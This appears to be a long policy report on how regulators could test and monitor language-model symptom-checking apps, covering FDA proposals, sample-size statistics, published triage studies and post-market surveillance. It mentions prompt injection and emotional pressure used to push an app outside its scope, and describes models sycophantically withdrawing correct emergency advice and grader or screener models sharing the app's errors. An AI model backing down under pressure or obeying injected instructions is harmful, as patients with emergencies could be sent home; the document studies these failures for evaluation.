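Innolitics lists three things the FDA would look at for escalation: how soon a device escalates as a case develops, whether it avoids reassuring people too much, and whether it escalates too much or too little. Testing the second requires a conversation, because a test that scores only first replies would pass a model that gives the right advice and then backs down. For example, a man with a possible heart attack might reply to "go to an emergency department" with "my wife says it's heartburn, and I had a curry last night". A model that tends to agree with its user could then back down, although nothing he has said makes a heart attack unlikely.

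Scope tests check whether a user can get the product to act outside its scope. One method is prompt injection, which adds text to the conversation to try to override the developer's instructions. Another is emotional pressure, such as a user saying he can't afford an ambulance and begging for the name of a pill. Because needless refusal also counts as a failure, the test set should pair each of these attempts with a harmless request that resembles it. For example, "How much aspirin should I take?" is outside version B's scope, but "I took an aspirin an hour ago, does that change anything?" is a symptom report that the app has to handle.

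Calibration means that a product's confidence matches how often it is right. If a weather forecaster predicts a 70% chance of rain on 100 days, it should rain on about 70 of them. Version B gives no percentages, but its wording still conveys confidence. A company could have readers sort the replies into "sure" and "unsure" without seeing the correct answers, and then compare the error rates. If the app is wrong as often when it sounds sure as when it hedges, users can't tell from its wording which replies are more likely to be right. The FDA would treat false confidence about contested or outdated information as a safety failure. The remedy is deferral, where the app tells the user it can't judge and gives them a nurse's number.

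A language model differs most from a question tree in repeatability. The FDA would test repeated runs, paraphrases, changes in the order of information and long conversations. If an app gives dangerously mild advice in one of every ten runs of the same message, a single run has a 10% chance of revealing the fault, ten runs have a 65% chance (1 − 0.9^10) and 30 runs have about a 96% chance. A company that runs each test case once could therefore miss most such faults in individual cases, even if its estimate of the overall error rate is accurate.

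### Hallucinations

A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. The obvious danger in version B is invented reassurance, such as the app telling the man that his pulse is normal when he never mentioned his pulse, and using this to justify a doctor's appointment. The app could also give the right advice for invented reasons. That would do less immediate harm, but he might ignore the advice if he noticed that the reasons were invented.

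In 2024 an advisory committee to the FDA recommended that makers report hallucination rates, repeatability, error rates, error severity and stress test results before sale. The committee recognised that this may be difficult for a product built on another company's foundation model, and suggested that the maker supply what it can about the data behind that model. The MHRA also addressed hallucinations in a workshop of its AI Airlock programme.

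A single hallucination rate is not very informative, because most hallucinations in a triage conversation would be trivial. If the app makes a false statement in 3% of conversations, it matters whether it misdescribed what the pancreas does or wrongly told someone that their chest pain is muscular. The company would do better to report the rate of false statements that could change what a person does, and count each one as an error even if the app recommended the right place of care.

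### Five kinds of clinical confirmation

Benchmarking leaves out real users, and the FDA suggests five ways to bring them in. They are listed from least to most rigorous, which is also from least to most patient exposure:

1. Retrospective evaluation, which tests the app on real messages from the past.
2. Shadow deployment, where the app answers live cases but nobody giving or receiving care sees the answers.
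3. Standardised patient interactions, in which trained actors play people with particular illnesses.
4. Clinician adjudication, in which clinicians judge the device's handling of real cases, sometimes without knowing which answers came from the device.
5. A prospective study, which follows new users and may be a randomised trial.

None of these methods fully tests version B. With old messages, the patients' eventual diagnoses may be known, but the app can't ask them follow-up questions. Shadow deployment needs an existing service, such as a nurse advice line, and people tell nurses things they might not type into a phone. Actors can answer follow-up questions, but they work from a script and probably describe their symptoms more tidily than a frightened patient would.

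Only a prospective study shows what people do after reading the advice, but it is a poor way to count missed emergencies. If 2% of users have an emergency, the company has to follow up 15,000 users to observe 300 emergencies. A sensible plan would measure misses with retrospective cases, selected to include many emergencies, and use a smaller prospective study to find out whether users understand and follow the advice.

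The FDA is therefore reasonable to suggest that a prospective study might not always be necessary, but it has not said when one would be. Lenz considers the five methods reasonable and finds precedents for them with other types of device. She expects the difficulty to be sample sizes and statistics, on which the FDA has asked for suggestions.

### Compared with whom

An error rate is hard to interpret without a comparison. According to Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats "board exam" model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026), the FDA suggests comparing a device with a panel of clinicians whose consensus reflects the standard of care, or with "a median clinician in practice." For some products, the test might compare a clinician working with the device to one working alone. That design would suit the nurse variant of version B, because the product relies partly on the nurse to overrule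 bad advice.

Whether an app passes could depend on what it is compared with. Suppose version B misses 2% of emergencies, a panel of emergency doctors reading the same messages misses 1%, and a typical family doctor misses 4%. Version B fails against the panel but passes against the family doctor. Wilson Sonsini adds that the FDA also asks whether to compare a device with the care people would otherwise get, including no care. By that comparison, version B looks very good if 15% of people in this situation would have stayed at home without it.

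That last comparison is probably the most relevant to public health, but also the easiest to abuse, because almost anything is better than doing nothing and many of the app's users could have called a nurse instead. A company that relies on this comparison should have to show what its own users would have done without the app.

### Who marks the exam

Adjudicators have to decide which test cases were emergencies, and the FDA's principles would require them to be independent of both the maker and the model's supplier. Typically, two doctors would judge each case separately and a third would settle disagreements. The principles would also require the maker to set its methods and pass marks in advance and to base its scoring rules on guidelines or expert validation.

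The accuracy of the doctors' judgements limits what a test can show. If the doctors wrongly label 2% of 300 cases as emergencies, a perfect app will appear to miss six. A company that wants to prove a miss rate below 1% may have to put more effort into labelling the cases correctly than into running the tests.

Because paying doctors to grade a model's answers is expensive, the FDA is considering whether a language model could do some of the grading. *Performance Assessment Strategies for Generative AI Applications in Healthcare* (2025), a paper by FDA researchers, divides evaluation into benchmarks, human evaluation and evaluation by models, and examines how each balances rigour against practicality and scale. Aldo Badano, an FDA scientist, had already presented the same three categories to the advisory committee. According to the FDA summary of that meeting, he described expert review as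 clinically relevant but subjective and costly, and said automated evaluation needs careful oversight to prevent leakage between models.

Innolitics quotes the August 2026 paper as stating that the rules on independence would still apply "when the expert adjudicator is itself an LLM." The firm welcomes this and suggests having doctors mark 1,000 cases instead of 10,000, then using their marks to train a model to mark the rest. Innolitics has a commercial interest in the idea because it sells this kind of test system, but the saving would be real.

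*Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024) notes that language models agree well with human judges on general instructions, but questions whether this holds where judging needs specialist knowledge. The models it tested are now old. A more lasting problem is that a judge built on the same foundation model as the app may make the same errors, and so mark a missed heart attack as correct.

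Rare errors are also hard to audit. If 100 of 10,000 test conversations contain dangerous advice, a judge that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 2% of the rest will flag 288 conversations. Doctors can read those 288 and find 90 real errors. The other ten are among the 9,712 conversations that the judge passed, so a doctor who reads 1,000 of these should expect to find about one. Doctors therefore have to read a large sample of the passed conversations to estimate how many errors the judge missed, which reduces the work it saves.

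### A test plan for version B

Suppose the company decides before testing that it must show, with 95% confidence, that the app sends fewer than 1% of people with a real emergency to anything less urgent than emergency care.

If a company runs its symptom checker once on each of 300 emergencies from 300 different people and finds no misses, the 95% upper bound on the miss rate is just under 1%. If the true miss rate were 1%, the chance of 300 correct answers in a row would be 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. Dividing three by the number of cases approximates the upper bound when there are no misses. To bring the bound down to 0.1%, the company would need about 3,000 emergencies without a miss.

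A good app can fail the 300-case test by chance. An app that misses only one emergency in 1,000 on average has a 26% chance of missing at least one in the test, and a single miss raises the upper bound on its miss rate to about 1.6%. With 1,000 cases, the app could miss up to four and keep the bound below 1%, so the same app would pass more than 99% of the time. A company confident in its app therefore has good reason to pay for the larger test.

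Running 100 cases ten times each provides less evidence than running 1,000 different cases once, because an app that misses a case once is more likely to miss it again. Statisticians measure this with the within-case correlation, which is 0 if runs of the same case are no more alike than runs of different cases, and 1 if every run of a case gives the same result. The equivalent number of independent cases is the total number of runs divided by [1 + (runs per case − 1) × correlation]. With a correlation of 0.5, the 1,000 runs are equivalent to 1,000 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 182 independent cases.

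If all 1,000 runs were correct, the upper bound on the miss rate would be roughly 1.6%, not the 0.3% that the company might advertise. More repeats would hardly help, because even 1,000 runs of each case would be equivalent to just under 200 independent cases. The 0.5 used for clustering is also an assumption, because a test with no misses can't show how misses cluster. The same problem arises if someone turns 30 patient stories into 300 by changing ages and names.

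Repeated runs still belong in the plan, because they reveal unstable advice. They just can't replace different patients.

An app that sends everybody to an emergency department would pass the tests described so far. Suppose 10,000 people use version B in a week and 200 of them have an emergency. The table shows what happens if the app misses 1% of those emergencies and sends different shares of the other 9,800 people to hospital.

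| Share of non-emergencies sent to hospital | Unnecessary visits | Share of hospital advice that was right |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 980 | 17% |
| 30% | 2,940 | 6% |
| 100% | 9,800 | 2% |

At an over-triage rate of 30%, about 15 of every 16 people the app sends to hospital don't need to go. They crowd emergency departments, and users also learn to distrust the app's warnings, so some will ignore a correct one. A limit on over-triage alone would be worse, since an app that sent nobody to hospital would pass. The company needs both limits and has to meet them with the same version and settings. Otherwise it could tune one version to catch emergencies and another to avoid false alarms, then report the better figure from each.

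Over-triage is more common, so it takes fewer cases to measure well. If the app sends 120 of 600 non-emergencies to hospital, which is 20%, the upper bound is about 23%. The complete plan might look like this:

| Test | Cases | Limit set in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Under-triage | 1,000 different emergencies, one run each | At most four misses |
| Over-triage | 600 different non-emergencies, one run each | Upper bound below 25% |
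| Repeatability | 100 of the cases above, 30 runs each | Doctors review every case with mixed advice |
| Conversations | 200 exchanges with pressure, late symptoms or requests outside scope | No withdrawal of correct emergency advice |
| Use by patients | A prospective study of ordinary users | Most users can repeat the advice and its urgency correctly |

These limits are illustrations. A regulator could reasonably want a much lower miss rate for heart attacks than for broken wrists. Subgroups also need more cases than this plan has. If only 60 of the 1,000 emergencies involve people over 80 and the app misses none of them, the upper bound on the miss rate for that group is still nearly 5%. The company should include extra cases from any group it expects the app to serve badly.

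### Comments on the competency idea

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) supports rigorous testing but objects to the word "competency", because it implies that a system has general, human-like ability. It wants the FDA to ask for tests of specific tasks, such as gathering information or recognising when to escalate, and for a clear account of where a product is unreliable. It also wants industry and standards bodies to help write the tests, and asks for examples of when shadow deployment would be enough.

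In practice the two positions are fairly close, since the FDA would also choose test elements according to intended use. But the Chamber has a point about the word, because a patient who reads that an app has "passed a competency assessment" may assume that it can do what a doctor does, when it was tested only on recommending a place of care. Industry's expertise would help in writing the tests, but companies shouldn't set the pass marks for their own products.

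Lenz objects that benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially verification and validation, the terms device makers already use for checking that a product meets its specification and that it meets users' needs. New names may confuse more than they clarify. She also points out that pass marks should come from a product's design requirements, and that the FDA doesn't discuss how to write such requirements for a device whose output varies. This gap matters because a complete requirement, such as "the app gives safe advice", can't be tested, and easily tested ones, such as "the app sends heart attacks to an emergency department", are incomplete.

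Groups representing doctors and hospitals were more concerned about who does the testing. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that they want technology companies to be responsible for safety and performance, because they consider the makers best equipped to evaluate their own tools. Doctors have an interest in this answer, but it is hard to see who else could be responsible for version B, since the man uses the app without a doctor or hospital involved. The AMA, the largest American doctors' association, has called for oversight based on risk, which is compatible with almost every position in the debate.

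The most fundamental doubt is whether the FDA has the authority to do this. States license doctors, and the FDA does not regulate the practice of medicine. Law360 reports that some legal experts have this concern about devices that can perform a doctor's duties. One could argue that software which examines patients and decides what they need is practising medicine, and that an exam modelled on medical licensing is in effect a medical licence.

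The Congressional Research Service explains that the FDA has authority over software functions that meet the statutory definition of a device, and that definition has no exception for work that doctors used to do. For example, the FDA reviewed IDx-DR as a device even though it makes a finding that would otherwise need an eye specialist. This is consistent with Lenz's view that the ideas for testing before sale appear to fit existing processes.

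The reply seems convincing for version B, at least before sale. A reviewer who asks how often an app misses heart attacks is asking for ordinary evidence of safety and effectiveness, whatever the agency calls the test. The doubts are stronger if the FDA wants to copy the rest of medical licensing, such as by regularly re-examining a product that nobody has deliberately changed.

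## How well language models triage when tested

In recent studies, language models missed from about 1% to more than 50% of urgent cases. Much of the variation comes from how researchers wrote the cases, how they let the model answer, and who decided which answer was right. Results also depend on the model tested, and most of the models in the published studies have since been replaced.

### People using chatbots

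In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 adults in the UK written medical scenarios to treat as their own. The ten scenarios ranged from a common cold to a subarachnoid haemorrhage (a bleed around the brain). Participants chose a level of care on a five-step scale, from self-care to an ambulance, and named the conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right level for each scenario. The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines and trusted sites such as the NHS website. Each group produced 600 answers.

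When the models received the full scenario directly, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in less than 44.2%. They were no better than the control group at choosing the level of care, and worse at naming conditions.

The researchers read 30 conversations closely, and in 16 of them the first message left out something the model needed. Only seven of those 16 people mentioned further symptoms later. Across all the conversations, the models named a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of cases, so people also failed to use many correct suggestions. A model typically suggested about two conditions. A third of the suggestions were right, and people's final lists were hardly more accurate. The models were also inconsistent. Two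 people described a subarachnoid haemorrhage in very similar words, and one got advice to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

For the example app, this is a bigger problem for version C, which lists conditions, than for version B, which names a place of care. Adding a human user lowered accuracy by about 60 percentage points on conditions but only about 12 on the level of care. Version B also gives one instruction, so its users don't have to choose from a list. But even without a user, the models were mediocre at choosing the level of care.

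Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024. Newer models would presumably score higher when tested alone, but it is less clear that people using them would do better. The participants were also healthy people reading a script, and a frightened person might describe their symptoms better or worse than they did.

The study also casts doubt on two cheaper alternatives to testing with real people. Models sometimes scored over 80% on exam questions about an illness when their users scored under 20% on scenarios involving it. When a language model played the patient, it chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time, more often than real people did, and its results only weakly predicted which scenarios real people would find hard.

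### Letting the model lead the interview

*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif et al., 2026), a Google study, tested whether a chatbot does better when it asks questions than when it lets the user lead. The researchers randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users, who described their own symptoms, to five versions of a chat agent. One version let the user lead, as most consumer chatbots do. The other four interviewed the user first, and their accuracy, measured by whether the right diagnosis was among the top five suggestions, was about 28% higher on average. Accuracy did not clearly differ between agents that followed a standard list of medical questions and agents that chose their own.

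In 517 cases, clinicians also listed likely diagnoses from the same transcripts. Other clinicians, who did not know who had written each list, judged the model's lists more accurate. The comparison somewhat favours the model, because the clinicians who wrote lists could not ask their own questions. The correct diagnoses were those that participants said a health care provider had given them, and fewer than one in ten participants reported one. The study used Gemini 2.0 Flash, which has since been replaced.

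Interviewing would probably also help the man with the tight chest in version B, but Breda and colleagues measured diagnosis, not urgency. A model can diagnose a patient correctly and still misjudge how urgently they need care, as ChatGPT Health did in another study.

### The ChatGPT Health test

Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested ChatGPT Health just after its launch, from 9 to 11 January 2026, when it ran on a version of GPT-5-mini. They wrote 30 scenarios, each with and without objective findings such as blood results, which made 60 short written cases. They varied the patient's race and sex, obstacles to getting care, and whether the message included a remark such as a friend's opinion that the symptoms were nothing serious. That gave 16 variants of each case and 960 replies. ChatGPT Health had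 to choose one of four levels of urgency, from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department now.

In 33 of 64 replies about emergencies (51.6%), the model under-triaged the case by recommending seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. It also over-triaged 65% of the non-urgent cases, though it sent none of them to an emergency department. The 51.6% figure got a lot of press attention, but it comes from four vignettes about either an asthma attack or diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood dangerously acidic.

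| Emergency vignette | Replies that under-triaged it |
|---|---|
| Asthma attack, symptoms only | 15 of 16 |
| Asthma attack, with measurements | 13 of 16 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 0 of 16 |
| Ketoacidosis, with blood results | 5 of 16 |

If replies to the same vignette had a correlation of 0.5, these 64 replies would provide about as much information as eight independent cases. They therefore don't show that ChatGPT Health missed half of all emergencies. It missed one asthma case almost every time, but missed no emergencies in a separate set of 128 replies about stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta. Girish Nadkarni, one of the researchers, said in OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026) that the trouble came in cases with an "element of time". Neither set of emergencies included a heart attack.

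The ketoacidosis misses are still worrying, because the model recognised the illness but called it early or mild and recommended outpatient care. In some replies it cited the blood results as reassuring. In borderline cases, remarks from friends and family raised the share of changed recommendations from 3.3% to 13.3%. Only slightly more than half of the changes were towards less urgent care.

The test also exposed a fault in a safeguard, a banner with a crisis line. The banner appeared in all 16 replies when a 27-year-old wrote that he had thought about taking a lot of pills, but in none when the same message included normal blood results.

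### The dispute over method

OpenAI's spokesperson, Brianna Bower, told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the test's design was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios." According to Medical Economics, the company argues that ChatGPT Health is built for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, while the test allowed one message and one answer. Ramaswamy and colleagues had anticipated this objection, and argue that real users give less complete information than a doctor's vignette, so a system that fails on vignettes is unlikely to do better with real users.

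*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested six newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on the same 60 vignettes. It did not test ChatGPT Health itself. The miss rate on the four emergency vignettes varied a great deal with the wording of the message and the form of the answer.

| Message | Answer | Emergencies under-triaged |
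|---|---|---|
| Original wording | One of four letters | 17% |
| Original wording | Free text | 35% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | One of four letters | 21% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 50% |

With the rewritten messages, every free-text "miss" was in the 24-to-48-hour category. The replies typically told the patient to be seen that day, and to go to the emergency department if, for example, a home test for ketones was high or they couldn't do one. A doctor who reviewed two of these replies considered both safe. The doctor also disagreed that the asthma patient, who could still speak in full sentences, clearly needed an emergency department.

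This is good evidence that 51.6% is not a stable property of language models, but weaker evidence that their advice is safe. In about 60% of the free-text answers, the advice to go to hospital depended on something the patient had to check or report. This leaves part of the triage to patients, and Bean and colleagues found that people do that part badly. Fraile Navarro and colleagues want tests with several turns and scripted patient answers, which would at least show what the model recommends once it has the missing fact. They also withdrew their earlier general claim that natural conversation rescues triage performance, after the original vignettes gave the opposite result.

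OpenAI's objection is weaker for version B than for ChatGPT Health. Version B is designed to name one place of care, so forcing it to choose is a fair test as long as it can ask its questions first.

### A product that failed its own test

Verily, a health technology company and sister company of Google, ran the closest thing to a regulatory test. In *Patient-Facing AI System for Symptom Guidance Using Simulated Encounters and Physician Review*, Patwardhan, Verma and colleagues (2026) tested a fixed version of Verily's Personal Health Assistant, which ran on GPT-5.4-mini. They generated 772 usable cases from published protocols for telephone nurses, and a language model played each patient over several turns. Panels of five doctors judged how urgent each case was without seeing the product's answer, and the most common judgement counted as correct. The upper end of each 95% confidence interval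 had to fall below a limit the company had set in advance.

| Error | Result | 95% interval | Limit | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent case under-triaged | 28 of 406 (6.9%) | 4.6–9.8% | 5% | No |
| Non-urgent case sent to self-care | 56 of 305 (18.4%) | 14.2–23.2% | 15% | No |
| Over-triage | 40 of 364 (11.0%) | 8.0–14.7% | 30% | Yes |

Verily deserves credit for publishing a failure. The product's over-triage rate was well below the limit, so the company could perhaps make it more cautious and still stay within that limit.

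The result also depends heavily on disputed cases. The product missed three of the 312 urgent cases on which all the doctors agreed (1.0%) and 25 of the other 94 (about 27%). A company could therefore get a much better score by dropping the disputed cases, and could justify this as removing unreliable labels. But real patients bring ambiguous symptoms, so a reviewer should want both figures.

Neither figure can be compared directly with the 1% limit on missed emergencies in the earlier test plan for version B. Verily's urgent category included cases that could go to an urgent care clinic instead of a hospital. The patients were also simulated, and Bean and colleagues found simulated patients to be a poor substitute for real people.

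### Real patients and older methods

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE, a Google research chatbot, with 100 patients of a Boston primary care clinic in the days before an urgent care appointment. A doctor watched every conversation live and could stop it. No doctor had to stop a conversation, though in one case the doctor asked further questions to rule out an emergency, and in another clarified when the patient should seek emergency care.

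Two of the 100 patients missed their appointments. For the other 98, AMIE listed the final diagnosis in 90% of cases and ranked it first in 56%. Evaluators who didn't know the source rated AMIE's diagnoses and plans about as highly as the clinicians', but found the clinicians' plans more practical and cheaper.

That is encouraging for history-taking, but it doesn't measure triage, because clinic staff had already screened out anyone who needed emergency care. The study also excluded pregnant patients and mental health complaints, and had no control group. Halfway through, the researchers switched from Gemini 2.5 Pro to the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the 100 conversations cover two versions of the system.

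Comparisons with older methods are scattered. The systematic review *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* (2026) found under-triage rates of 2% to 17.2% and over-triage rates of 8% to 29%. Not all of these tools are language models, since one study dates from the COVID-19 surge. In the study with the highest rates, the older symptom checker Ada over-triaged 57.1% of cases, about twice as many as the newer tool. None of the studies reported serious harm from a tool. In one study, 53% of the people the tool classed as emergencies did not visit an emergency department within 48 hours. Some of them probably didn't need to, but version B's maker can't assume that correct advice leads to a hospital visit.

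*Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?* (2026) tested two language models and nurses, in principle a tougher comparison, against doctors' ratings of about 1,500 children. Nurses assigned the same urgency as the doctors in only 53.1% of cases, compared with 76.1% for ChatGPT-4o and 47.0% for Grok 3. Both models have since been replaced. The study treats the doctors as correct by definition, so it measures agreement with doctors and not what happened to the children. For version B, a comparison with nurses on a telephone advice line would be more useful, because neither they nor the app can see the patient.

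### Results for newer models

The most recent figures are better but still don't settle how well language models triage. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (2026) compares three models on respiratory questions. Of each model's 50 replies to high-risk questions, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged four (8%), Gemini 3.5 Flash eight (16%) and Grok 4.1 eleven (22%). Even if the 50 replies count as independent cases, ChatGPT-5.5's true rate could be from about 2% to 19%. OpenAI and Google have since released newer models.

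*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) gives little support for catching the remaining errors by asking the model how sure it is and sending doubtful cases to a nurse. The chatbots under-triaged 23 emergencies and reported high confidence every time. They also reported high confidence in nearly 96% of all their rated answers, so the rating gave almost no information about which answers were wrong.

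### Why vignettes are weak evidence for approval

A vignette's author has already decided which facts matter and written them down clearly, which is much of the work of triage. The author also chooses the mix of cases. *Generating Population-Linked Case Vignettes From Nationwide Triage Data* (2026) partly remedies this by building cases from the records of Germany's 116117 medical on-call service, so that they resemble what people report. But those records leave out everyone who never contacted the service, and they reduce many answers to broad categories.

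Published cases also become less useful as tests over time. Bean and colleagues wrote new scenarios so that the models could not have seen them in training. Ramaswamy and colleagues put their vignettes and the replies online, which made the replication possible, but a model trained since then may have been trained on the answers. A high score on those 60 vignettes in 2027 would be weak evidence that a model triages well. Verily's cases have a milder version of this problem because they follow a published nursing handbook that may well be in the training data.

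Some results are impossible to interpret because the researchers ran each variant of a vignette only once. In the ketoacidosis vignette with blood results, ChatGPT Health under-triaged four of eight Black patients and one of eight white patients. That difference could be due to racial bias or chance, and the data can't show which. Across all the clear cases, the researchers found no significant difference by race, but their results are compatible with an under-triage rate anywhere from 8 percentage points lower to 14 points higher for Black patients than for white patients.

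For a company that wants to sell across the EU, the biggest gap in the evidence concerns language and literacy. Bean and colleagues recruited only English speakers. The AMIE study required patients to have English as their main language and to use a computer instead of a phone, and just over half of the participants reported high health literacy. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* lists use in other languages among the subjects that the ChatGPT Health team still wants to study. Small interface details can matter too. In *Agreement and Classification Performance of a Mobile Self-Triage Application* (2026), a study of a rule-based app, the researchers suspect that a pain slider that started in the middle led to over-triage. A reviewer cannot tell from this evidence how version B would respond to a Polish speaker with poor spelling.

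### Measured against the FDA's list

The table compares these studies with the five kinds of clinical confirmation in the FDA's discussion paper and shows what version B would still need.

| Kind of confirmation | Nearest existing evidence | Missing for version B |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective evaluation | Breda and colleagues' clinicians reviewed real users' conversations, for diagnosis | Real messages from people later found to have emergencies, scored for urgency |
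| Shadow deployment | None of these studies | The app answering a nurse line's calls without anyone seeing its advice |
| Standardised patients | Earlier AMIE studies with trained actors, mainly on diagnosis and treatment | Actors with emergencies who reveal symptoms only when asked |
| Clinician adjudication | Blinded ratings in the SymptomAI and AMIE studies | Blinded ratings of urgency in unscreened cases |
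| Prospective study | AMIE, with 100 patients and emergencies screened out | Users at home, followed to see what they did and what illness they had |

Verily's test is not in the table because it used only synthetic cases, which makes it a benchmark. According to Innolitics, the FDA would let synthetic cases supplement real ones where data are scarce, but the evaluation would start from real patient inputs.

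Shadow deployment, in which the app assesses nurse-line calls in the background, looks like the most practical study to run first. Nurse lines already take unscreened callers, including people having heart attacks, and a health service could link the calls to later hospital records. If the app missed an emergency, no one would be harmed, because the nurse would still handle the call.

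## Monitoring a product whose answers vary

Tests before sale cover one version of a product and one set of cases. A language-model symptom checker may run on a different model six months later, and users may describe symptoms that the tests didn't cover. American, European and British law all require makers to monitor their devices after sale, but the rules suit devices that fail in ways people notice. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) points out that the British rules assume changes in performance are discrete and detectable, while some AI systems change continuously and in ways that are hard to observe.

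### The duties in force

The reporting deadlines in the table run from the day the maker becomes aware of the event.

| | United States | European Union | Great Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing duty | Handle complaints and correct their causes | Follow a written surveillance plan | Follow a written surveillance plan |
| Periodic report | Only for devices with premarket approval | Class IIa every two years, IIb and III every year | The same, and class I every three years |
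| Serious incident | 30 days | 15 days | 15 days |
| Death | 30 days | 10 days | 10 days |
| Urgent threat to public health | Five working days | Two days | Two days |

An American maker has to report an event if its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. It also has to report a malfunction that would be likely to do so if it happened again. The regulation defines a malfunction as a failure to meet specifications or otherwise perform as intended, which is hard to apply to a language model. Suppose the FDA authorised version B of the example app with a known miss rate of 1%. The app tells the man with the tight chest to rest, but his wife drives him to hospital in time. Because the advice did no harm, the company has to report the case only if it was a malfunction. The company could argue that it wasn't, since its specification allows one miss in 100, though the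 FDA might well disagree.

The American quality-system rules changed in February 2026, when the Quality Management System Regulation took effect. As Lenz points out, the regulation requires manufacturers to verify a product again when they change its design. A language model's performance can get worse without a design change, for instance because different people start using it.

The European rules fit this problem somewhat better. They require the maker's surveillance plan to include indicators and thresholds for reassessing the balance of benefit and risk, and the maker must report a statistically significant increase in non-serious incidents. The British rules, in force since 16 June 2025, contain a similar duty to report trends.

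From August 2028, the AI Act will also require makers of high-risk devices to actively collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life. They can include this in their existing surveillance plan. For medical devices, the Act requires incident reports only for breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, because device law already covers injuries. If version B gave women milder advice than men, its maker might have to report that under the AI Act, and any resulting deaths under the Medical Device Regulation.

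All these duties apply only if the product is a device that the regulator oversees. Of the three, only the EU would clearly require the maker of version B to look for missed emergencies.

### Why incident reports miss most triage errors

Suppose version B tells the man to see a doctor later in the week, and he thanks the app. That night he gets worse, and an ambulance takes him to hospital. The doctors treat him for a heart attack and have no particular reason to ask which apps he used. He may remember the advice as reasonable, or think that he described his symptoms badly. If he dies, his family may never open the conversation. It looks like a success in the company's logs because he got an answer, thanked the app and left.

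Other missed emergencies resolve without treatment, so nobody learns that the advice was wrong. Over-triage also produces few reports, because people who wait for hours and then learn they have something minor, such as heartburn, are mostly relieved.

Reports can be hard to interpret. Because the model's answers vary, the company may enter the same message and get the right advice. Without a log of the original conversation and the model version, nobody can tell whether the app failed or the user misremembered. Even the log can't show whether the advice kept the user at home, since they might have stayed there anyway.

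American hospitals must report deaths that a device may have contributed to, but they can't report a device they don't know about. The MHRA's report recommends strengthening incident reporting for AI devices, including the Yellow Card scheme, as a complement to active monitoring. Pairing the two seems right, because better forms wouldn't help people who don't know that anything went wrong.

### An update that makes the app worse

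Suppose version B handles 100,000 conversations a month, of which 2,000 (2%) are emergencies, and the app misses 5% of those emergencies. That rate is well above the 1% limit in the earlier test plan, but it is plausible because real users leave out details. If an update then raises the miss rate to 8%, the app misses 160 emergencies a month instead of 100.

If one missed emergency in 50 leads to a report, the company would receive about three reports a month instead of two. It would need roughly a year of reports to have a good chance of distinguishing the update's effect from random variation. By then the update would have caused about 720 additional missed emergencies.

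If the company instead had doctors read a random sample of 500 conversations, it would learn almost nothing about the update's effect from whether they found a missed emergency. Such a sample contains about ten emergencies, and the chance that at least one was missed is 39% before the update and 55% after it.

Now suppose doctors review 1,000 emergencies. They should find about 50 misses before the update and 80 after it. If the company treated 65 or more misses as an alarm, chance alone would cause a false alarm in about 2% of months, and the company would catch this update about 97% of the time.

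### Finding the emergencies

A random sample would need 50,000 conversations to include 1,000 emergencies. At five minutes each, reading them would take more than 4,000 hours, or a month's full-time work for about 26 doctors. The company can't save time by reading only the conversations in which the app sent people to hospital, because those include no missed emergencies.

It needs another way to identify likely emergencies, such as a second model that screens every conversation. If the screener flags 95% of emergencies and 10% of everything else, it will flag 11,700 conversations a month, and about one in six will be an emergency. Doctors would have to read a little over 6,000 conversations to review 1,000 emergencies, which is expensive but possible.

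But the screener may miss the same emergencies as the app, just as a model that grades tests can share the app's errors. Suppose it flags 99% of the emergencies that the app handles correctly but only half of those the app misses. The company would then measure a miss rate of 2.6% when the true rate is 5%. If the update raised the true rate to 8% and also made the screener worse, so that it flagged only 30% of the missed emergencies, the company would measure 2.6% again and conclude that nothing had changed. A screener from a different supplier is safer, as is a simple written rule that flags everyone over 40 who mentions their chest.

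Doctors who read flagged conversations can judge whether the advice was reasonable given what the user typed, but they can't tell whether a user's chest tightness was a heart attack. Linking conversations to later hospital and death records would give better evidence of what happened, because the records can show that someone the app told to rest was in intensive care the next day.

Linkage can also work if only a minority of users agree to it. If one in five agreed, the records would contain about 400 emergencies a month, of which the symptom checker would miss 20 before the update and 32 after it. That difference is probably large enough to notice within a month or two. But people who agree may differ from those who refuse, and records can take weeks to arrive. Linkage is much easier for an NHS advice line, which can identify its callers in national records, than for an American app whose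 users see several unconnected providers.

### Benchmarks, drift and supervising models

According to Wilson Sonsini, the FDA's August 2026 discussion paper includes three monitoring methods. The first is clinician review of sampled conversations. The second is benchmarking on a schedule and after events such as a model change. The third is monitoring for drift, a gradual loss of performance as users, data or model components change.

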